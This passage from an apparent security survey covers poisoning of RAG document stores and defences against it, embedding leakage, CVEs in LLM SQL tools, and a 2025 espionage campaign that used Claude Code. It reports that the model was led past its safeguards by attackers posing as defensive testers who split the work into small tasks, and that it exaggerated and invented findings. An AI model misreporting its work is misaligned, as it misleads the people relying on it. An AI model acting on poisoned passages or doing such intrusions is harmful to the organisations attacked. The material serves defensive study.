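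Natural Questions covers well-known facts, and GPT-5-mini may have learned some of the correct answers in training. It could not have learned a small shop's returns policy that way. A planted passage about a company's private affairs might therefore have a higher success rate than these.

### Rerankers and filters

Many RAG systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and improves the order of the candidates. This takes too long for millions of passages but is practical for a few dozen. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained rerankers on ordinary questions and passages, with no examples of attacks. They also added the question to every candidate before reranking, so that planted passages no longer gained an advantage by repeating it.

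The table shows the success rates on 500 Natural Questions with the model Llama3-8B and one of the two rerankers they tried.

| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, natural prose | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| False text without the question | 37.0% | 27.6% |

The reranker worked best against the most artificial text. False text that did not repeat the question lost much less of its effect, probably because it used few of the tricks the reranker removes. Yang and colleagues then designed an attack for systems with rerankers. It imitates the confident, focused style that rerankers rank highly and, if the attacker has a copy of the reranker, changes about 1% of the characters to improve the ranking. They found this attack effective even with a single planted passage, so the large reductions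 in the table do not apply to attackers who prepare for a reranker.

Other defences filter the retrieved passages. *TRIS*, a system by Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), uses up to three checks:

1. It computes new embeddings with a different model, sorts the passages into three groups and keeps the largest.
2. It discards any passage whose opening closely repeats the question.
3. It asks a language model to answer the question from memory, and removes passages that clearly contradict that answer.

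The main test used only the first two checks. The attacker planted five PoisonedRAG passages for each of 100 questions per dataset, Contriever retrieved 50 passages, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the answers. The table also includes two earlier defences. RobustRAG examines each passage separately and combines the results, and TrustRAG ranks passages by a trust score. Each cell gives the figures for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, in that order.

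| Defence | Attack success rate | Correct answers under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67%, 87%, 64% | 33%, 13%, 32% |
| RobustRAG | 2%, 1%, 5% | 63%, 5%, 76% |
| TrustRAG | 2%, 11%, 20% | 74%, 57%, 60% |
| TRIS | 3%, 14%, 4% | 74%, 58%, 76% |

RobustRAG's 5% accuracy on HotpotQA is partly due to a poor setting. In a smaller test with a better setting, it answered 66.7% of questions correctly and attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues therefore do not claim that TRIS is more secure than a well-tuned RobustRAG. TRIS is much faster, taking about 0.35 seconds per question including generating the answer, because RobustRAG needs more than 30 calls to a language model.

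Most of TRIS's success in this test comes from recognising the repeated question, a check that alone cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. An attacker who knows about this check can reword the question, and the retriever still finds almost all the planted passages. These reworded attacks succeeded 45% of the time without a defence, 32% with the first two checks and 15% with all three. The third check added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

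The team did not test an attacker who also knows which second embedding model TRIS uses or its exact thresholds. Such an attacker could try to write passages that land in the largest group. TRIS also needs enough retrieved passages to sort. The attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time with five passages, but only 3% or 4% of the time with ten.

The third check depends on what the language model learned in training. In a small test with ten questions about events after that training, the check produced no judgement on any of them and removed no passages. It would probably do the same for questions about the shop's returns policy. The first two checks still removed all the planted passages in that test, but those passages had not been written to evade them.

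Simpler defences have done less well. Zou and colleagues reworded users' questions before retrieval, which lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%. They also tried to find planted passages by their unusual wording, but a language model had written most of the planted text, so it read as naturally as the honest passages. Zhang and colleagues added more passages with the correct answer. This cut the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG passage from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded 80% to 81% of the time. None of these tests let the attacker adapt to the defence.

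Published success rates can also differ because researchers count different questions. *GuardRAG* (2026), which tests its filter partly with attacks adapted to it, counts every question under attack. *RAGuard* (2026) counts only questions for which a poisoned document was among the retrieved candidates, which was 33 of 1,000 when 5% of the store was poisoned. An attack that succeeded on half of those 33 would have succeeded on less than 2% of all the questions, so operators need to know which questions a paper counts.

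### Tracing an answer to its passages

Another approach is to work out which words in the retrieved passages push the model towards its answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe a system called TRACE that does this before the model replies. For each passage, it takes a fixed phrase that could introduce an answer, y, and measures how strongly each piece of text affects the probability of that phrase:

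influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖.

Here xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th piece of text, usually a word or part of one, and ∇ measures how quickly the probability changes when xᵢ changes slightly. TRACE excludes common words and words from the question. If the same influential words appear in several passages, it uses them as the assumed answer and repeats the measurement. It raises an alarm if influential words still recur.

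TRACE exploits a weakness in PoisonedRAG, whose five planted passages all support the same false answer. With a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on about 13% of harmless questions. A more sensitive setting detected over 90% of attacks in nearly every test. TRACE also identified words from the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on two datasets and over 70% on HotpotQA, which could help an operator find the planted passages.

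But legitimate passages often support the same answer too. When Chen and colleagues chose 17 harmless questions for which at least three passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. The method is also poorly suited to attacks such as CorruptRAG, because a single planted passage doesn't create the repetition it detects. And it needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

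Other tools, such as RAGForensics and RAGOrigin (described in *Who Taught the Lie?*, 2025), find the passages responsible for a wrong answer after somebody has noticed it. RAGForensics uses a language model to do this, and took about nine seconds per question in a comparison where TRACE took just over one. These tools cannot protect the first customer who receives a false answer, but they can help the operator remove its source before others ask the same question.

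### What the attacker must be able to do

For each of these attacks, the attacker must be able to add text to the store. That is plausible where the system reads public websites, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could tamper with at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. It is much less plausible for a returns policy that only two employees can edit, though an insider or someone who has broken into an employee's account could still poison it. An attacker who can write directly to the vector database does not need to write text that matches the question, because they can pair a false passage with any embedding.

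The attacker also has to predict roughly what people will ask. The exact wording matters little, since most attacks still worked after the defender reworded the question. Prediction is easy for a shop, because many customers ask about returns. Xu and colleagues describe two attacks for when the questions are unknown. GASLITE tries to make a passage rank highly for any question about a chosen concept, and MIRAGE simulates different kinds of users to predict what they might ask. Planting many documents does not remove the need to predict questions. In the *RAGuard* tests, even with 30% of the store poisoned, the retriever found a poisoned document for only 190 of the 1,000 questions.

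The attack's success also depends on how many honest passages cover the subject. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. A company's documents may contain even fewer supporting passages, because businesses try to state each rule in one place. The shop's document store, for example, contains only one returns policy alongside the planted review.

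Finally, the retrievers in the main experiments rank passages by how well they match the question, regardless of who wrote them. A real system can also consider the source. The shop could answer questions about returns only from documents written by its staff, and use reviews only when a customer asks what other people think of a product. The planted review would then never reach the model for this question, however high its similarity score. A weaker defense would label each passage with its source and ask the model to prefer official ones, but the model might not always do so.

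Researchers have paid little attention to checking the sources of stored documents. Xu and colleagues counted only 4 defence papers that focus on the documents themselves, for example by recording where each one came from, although most attack papers describe attacks that begin there. Lu and colleagues leave testing source checks to future work. Source checks don't help when all the documents come from an open website, but they may be the cheapest protection available for a company's own assistant.

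### Refusals and stolen embeddings

An attacker may want the system to give no answer. Xu and colleagues list two attacks, Blocker and MutedRAG, that plant passages to make the model refuse legitimate questions. A competitor could use one to stop the shop's assistant from recommending a product. An attacker can also flood the document store with irrelevant documents that push the useful ones out of the results. *RAGuard* explicitly excludes this attack, because a filter that removes bad passages from the results cannot restore good ones that the retriever missed.

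The store can also leak information. An attacker can ask questions designed to make the model repeat private passages or reveal whether a particular document is in the store. Someone who steals the vector database may be able to learn about the documents without their original text, because embeddings are not encrypted. A thief who has the same embedding model can guess a passage, compute the guess's embedding, and measure how close it is to the stolen one. Revising the guess to bring it closer may gradually reveal what the passage was about, and sometimes its wording.

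Recovering text from stolen embeddings is easiest when the passages are short and have a predictable form. If a thief knows that a passage says "Customer 42 owes" followed by a whole number of euros up to 1,000, there are only about a thousand versions to try. Operators should therefore give embeddings the same access controls as their source documents, and delete both when a document has to be removed.

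## Evidence from deployed systems and recorded incidents

The researchers who poisoned document stores had set up those stores themselves, so no real customer received a false answer. Some other attacks have worked in settings closer to everyday use. An attack may have been shown in a simulation, on a research prototype, in a test on a product that companies sell or use, or against a real victim. The table gives the most realistic of these settings in which each attack family has worked. The last row covers attackers who use an AI agent to break into ordinary systems, whether or not those systems contain a model.

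| Attack family | Access needed | Meaning of "success" | Strongest setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a learned index before it is built | Knowledge of the existing keys and a way to add more | The index grows or lookups slow down | Research prototype: the PGM-index with up to 800 million keys |
| Crafted insertions and queries | A way to insert or look up keys | Memory runs out or lookups slow down | Research prototype: ALEX on servers with up to 512 GB of memory |
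| Poisoning the workload or data | A way to run queries that the model learns from, or to change rows | Estimates get worse, queries slow down, or indexes lose part of their benefit | Research prototypes: estimators and index advisors on benchmark data |
| Inferring private data | An account that can send queries | The attacker guesses a hidden fact or recovers hidden records | Products under test: PostgreSQL, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch |
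| Automated rewriting of SQL injections | A way to send requests and see which ones the filter blocks | The injection passes the filter | Products under test: commercial firewalls in front of a deliberately vulnerable application |
| Prompt injection | A chat with the model, or a way to write text it will read | The assistant does something unauthorised or gives a false answer | Products under test: data agents from Databricks and Google |
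| Backdoors | Control of some training data or of the model | A trigger produces harmful SQL | Research prototypes: models that the researchers poisoned themselves |
| Poisoning a document store | A way to add documents | The answer contains the attacker's false claim | Research prototypes: stores with up to 21 million passages |
| Using an AI agent to break in | A stolen password or an ordinary software flaw | The agent reaches and copies data | Real victims: a handful of organisations in 2025 |

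Only the last row involves real victims. The products in the fourth row leaked data through conventional code. The leaks through Bao and the PGM-index come from research experiments, and the Supabase leak was also a demonstration.

### Why the results cannot be ranked

The size of a reported number is a poor guide to how much harm an attack does. For example, one attack on the online shop might make username lookups ten times slower, another might give the optimizer a Q-error of 1,000, and a third might make the shop's assistant reveal the customer table in 1% of attempts.

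If a lookup used to take one microsecond, each login now takes nine microseconds longer, which no customer will notice. The Q-error doesn't slow the query if the optimizer picks the same plan as before, but it could add hours if the optimizer switches to a bad one. Each attempt at the third attack has only a 1% chance of success, but if the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 300 of them has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and one success exposes every customer.

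A slowdown factor compares speed before and after an attack, so an attack on a very fast component can produce a large factor but only a tiny delay. An estimation error occurs inside the system and may not cause harm. A success rate measures how often an attack works, not how much damage it does. Even two success rates may not be comparable, since one study counts injections that pass a filter and another counts false answers.

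To rank the attacks, an operator would need to measure their harm in a common unit, such as hours of lost service or the cost of a leak, and estimate how often attackers would try each one, which laboratory experiments cannot measure.

### Where companies use learned components

Attacks on learned indexes and optimizers matter more if companies use these components, and three of the teams that developed such attacks report that companies do. Schuster and colleagues state that Microsoft uses Bao in production. Zhang and colleagues, who built PACE, list three commercial systems with learned estimators of the kind they attack: Microsoft's SCOPE, which runs very large data-processing jobs; AutoWLM, the workload manager in Amazon Redshift; and Huawei's GaussDB. Sato and colleagues report that database systems and search engines, such as Infinity and Manticore Search, have begun to adopt the PGM-index.

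These statements are weaker evidence than a vendor's description of its current product, because the papers cite other publications for them and researchers who attack a component have a reason to present it as widely used. None of the three teams reports attacking a vendor's own version. The risk to commercial products therefore depends on how closely their designs match the assumptions behind each attack.

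An attacker targeting Bao must share a trained optimizer with the victim and be able to time queries. Schuster and colleagues argue that such sharing is normal within a database, because permissions limit which rows each user can read, but everyone uses the same optimizer, indexes and settings. An employee might therefore learn something about a colleague's queries. Learning about another company's queries would require Microsoft to train one model on several customers' workloads, and Bao's use in production does not establish that Microsoft does this.

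PACE needs an estimator that keeps learning from new queries. The evidence that a deployed system does this is strongest for SCOPE, because Zhang and colleagues cite the same 2018 publication for its learned estimator and for the practice of updating such models as queries arrive. PACE also assumes that the attacker can see the estimates and that the estimator is a neural network, since the attack works by calculating how the network will change as it trains. Attacking a product that uses decision trees, for example, would require a different method.

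AutoWLM is a more doubtful match. A workload manager decides when each query runs and how much of the machine it gets, and predictions of running time and memory are more useful for those decisions than row counts. Poisoning it might leave short queries waiting behind long ones, but PACE's results concern bad query plans, so they don't show how much damage an attacker could do to a scheduler.

The attack on the PGM-index has the most demanding assumptions, because the attacker must know every existing key and add more before the operator builds the index. Sato and colleagues defend this as the standard starting point for attack studies, since it separates the design's weakness from the restrictions of any one deployment. They suggest that an attacker with less knowledge could first estimate how the keys are distributed. In a marketplace's search engine, for instance, a seller can see other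 sellers' prices and add new ones by listing products. But poisoning a large index could mean listing millions of products.

### Public records of flaws in language-model SQL tools

The public record is more specific for tools that connect language models to databases. A reported security flaw in published software can receive a CVE number, which identifies it worldwide. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then lists the flaw with a description and usually a severity score from 0 to 10.

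Pedro and colleagues cite three CVE numbers as evidence that prompt injection already affects popular frameworks, but one of them, CVE-2024-36189, is wrong. It belongs to a flaw in Adobe Experience Manager, a program for managing websites, and has nothing to do with language models or SQL. According to CISA's *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of June 10, 2024* (2024), the flaw lets an attacker store a malicious script in a form field, and the script then runs in the browsers of people who visit the page.

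The intended record was probably NVD's *CVE-2023-36189*, whose number differs by one digit from the one cited. It describes an SQL injection flaw in SQLDatabaseChain, the part of LangChain that runs SQL written by a model. In versions before 0.0.247, a remote attacker could use the flaw to obtain sensitive information. Its severity score of 7.5 reflects a high risk to confidentiality and none to integrity or availability. The score may be too low, since Pedro and colleagues deleted tables and changed records through LangChain assistants.

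The second record, NVD's *CVE-2024-8309*, concerns another LangChain component, GraphCypherQAChain. NVD calls the flaw "SQL injection through prompt injection", although the component writes queries in Cypher, a language for databases that store networks of linked items. An attacker could read, change or delete data, including other customers' data on the same service.

Experts disagree widely about how serious this flaw is:

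| Assessor | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| NVD | 9.8, critical | An attacker can reach it easily over a network and do severe damage |
| huntr.dev, the bug-reporting platform that registered the flaw | 4.9, medium | The attack needs local access, is difficult and does limited damage |
| Red Hat, a software company | Low impact | LangChain's documentation already told developers to restrict access, and the attacker needs an exposed entry point |

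The reasons in the last row come from Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309*. All three ratings could be right for different installations. A public chatbot with full control of its database fits NVD's assumptions, while an analyst's private tool with a restricted account is much closer to the assumptions behind the other two ratings. A framework's severity score is therefore weak evidence of the danger to a particular company, because that danger depends on the choices of the developers who use the framework.

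The third record shows a weakness of filters that classify an SQL command by its first word. Neuron, a PHP framework for building AI agents, had a tool that was meant to give agents read-only access to a database. As NVD's *CVE-2025-67509* explains, the tool checked the first keyword and looked for certain forbidden words, but some commands that begin like a harmless search can also write files to the server. An attacker could exploit this through a public chatbot if the database account had permission to write files and the server allowed them in a location useful to the attacker. Neuron's developers fixed the tool in version 2.8.12.

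Pedro and colleagues call these cases incidents, but the records describe flaws and identify no victims. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023) lists exploitation of the first LangChain flaw as "none" in an assessment from October 2024. However, NVD links to a public page that it labels an exploit, so attackers had a method available whether or not anyone used it.

GCVE's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024), which covers the second LangChain flaw, includes a July 2026 estimate of a 13.8% chance that someone would try to exploit the flaw within 30 days. The estimate comes from a statistical model and is higher than for about 96% of scored vulnerabilities. It is a reason to install the update soon, but it does not mean that anyone has recorded an attack.

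### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In the clearest case with real victims, the attacker used a language model as a tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

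People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploration to attack, the use of stolen login details, and the choice of what data to take. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, sometimes at several operations per second. Anthropic based this rough estimate on the volume and timing of requests and on patterns of activity.

Databases were among the systems that Claude looked for inside a victim's network. At one technology company, the attackers had it search databases and other systems, extract data, and identify proprietary information by itself. Anthropic also outlines a typical database operation, in which Claude worked for two to six hours and a human operator for 5 to 20 minutes:

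| Stage | Claude's part | Human's part |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Logged in with stolen credentials | None listed |
| Exploring | Worked out how the database was organised and which accounts had the most power | None listed |
| Copying | Extracted account records and created an account for later access | None listed |
| Sorting | Ranked the data by sensitivity and usefulness, and wrote a summary | Reviewed the findings and approved what to take |

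The campaign relied on stolen credentials, ordinary software flaws and mostly freely available tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own code mainly connected these tools to Claude. None of this required a learned index, a poisoned estimator or a text-to-SQL assistant on the victim's side. Familiar precautions therefore still apply, including replacing exposed passwords, giving each account only the access it needs, and raising an alarm when an account suddenly copies whole tables.

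The attackers did have to mislead one model, Claude. They posed as employees of cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests and divided the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate. This worked long enough for the campaign to begin, but Anthropic eventually detected it because of its sustained activity.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

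Anthropic's account is strong evidence that such operations happen, because the company could see the requests sent to its model. It is weaker evidence of how much damage they do, because Anthropic does not name the victims or say how many databases were copied, and it could see only the part of the operation that used Claude.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* records the same campaign but refers readers to Anthropic's account, so it should not count as independent confirmation. Its summary mentions data extraction "across roughly 30 targets", which readers could take to mean that all of them lost data. Counting victims from such summaries may give a figure several times too high.

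Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations.

The limits of the 2025 campaign are a poor guide to what AI agents can do now, because models have improved since. Researchers can measure technical ability on simulated networks, but such a test is easier than a real attack if the safeguards are switched off and nobody is defending the network. A real attacker has to get past the safeguards, as the 2025 group did, and avoid detection by both the victim and the model's provider.

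### Why a lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence

Pedro and colleagues note that public reports of customer databases destroyed through prompt injection remain rare. They attribute this to limited disclosure and to how new these systems are. A company that restores a deleted table from a backup may have little reason to report the incident publicly.

How much silence reveals depends on how likely each attack is to become public. If victims notice, correctly identify and publish a share d of attacks, and the attacks are independent, the chance that n attacks leave no public report is

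(1 − d)ⁿ.

The absence of public reports is better evidence against conspicuous damage, such as deleted tables, than against attacks that slow queries. Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. If only 1% of attacks on query optimizers became public, there would be a 61% chance that fifty attacks produced no reports. If half of all table deletions became public, there would be only a 0.1% chance that ten deletions produced none.

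Slowdowns are especially hard to recognise as attacks. If the shop's searches take twice as long in December, the obvious explanation is Christmas shopping, and the owner may rent a larger server. To find a poisoned estimator, someone would have to compare its estimates with the true row counts, notice that they worsened after a particular update, and trace the change to particular queries. Retraining might fix the problem, but it might also remove the evidence if the operator keeps no copy of the old model. Breach-reporting laws mostly concern personal data, so operators would rarely have to report a slow database.

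Data theft is easier to notice, but investigators may not discover that an AI agent carried it out. The victim's logs would show a valid account reading tables, much as if a person had typed the commands. Unusual speed is a clue, though ordinary scripts are fast too.

Anthropic could identify the 2025 campaign because the attackers sent their instructions through its service. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers leave no such record with a provider, so the known cases probably overrepresent models that companies host and monitor.
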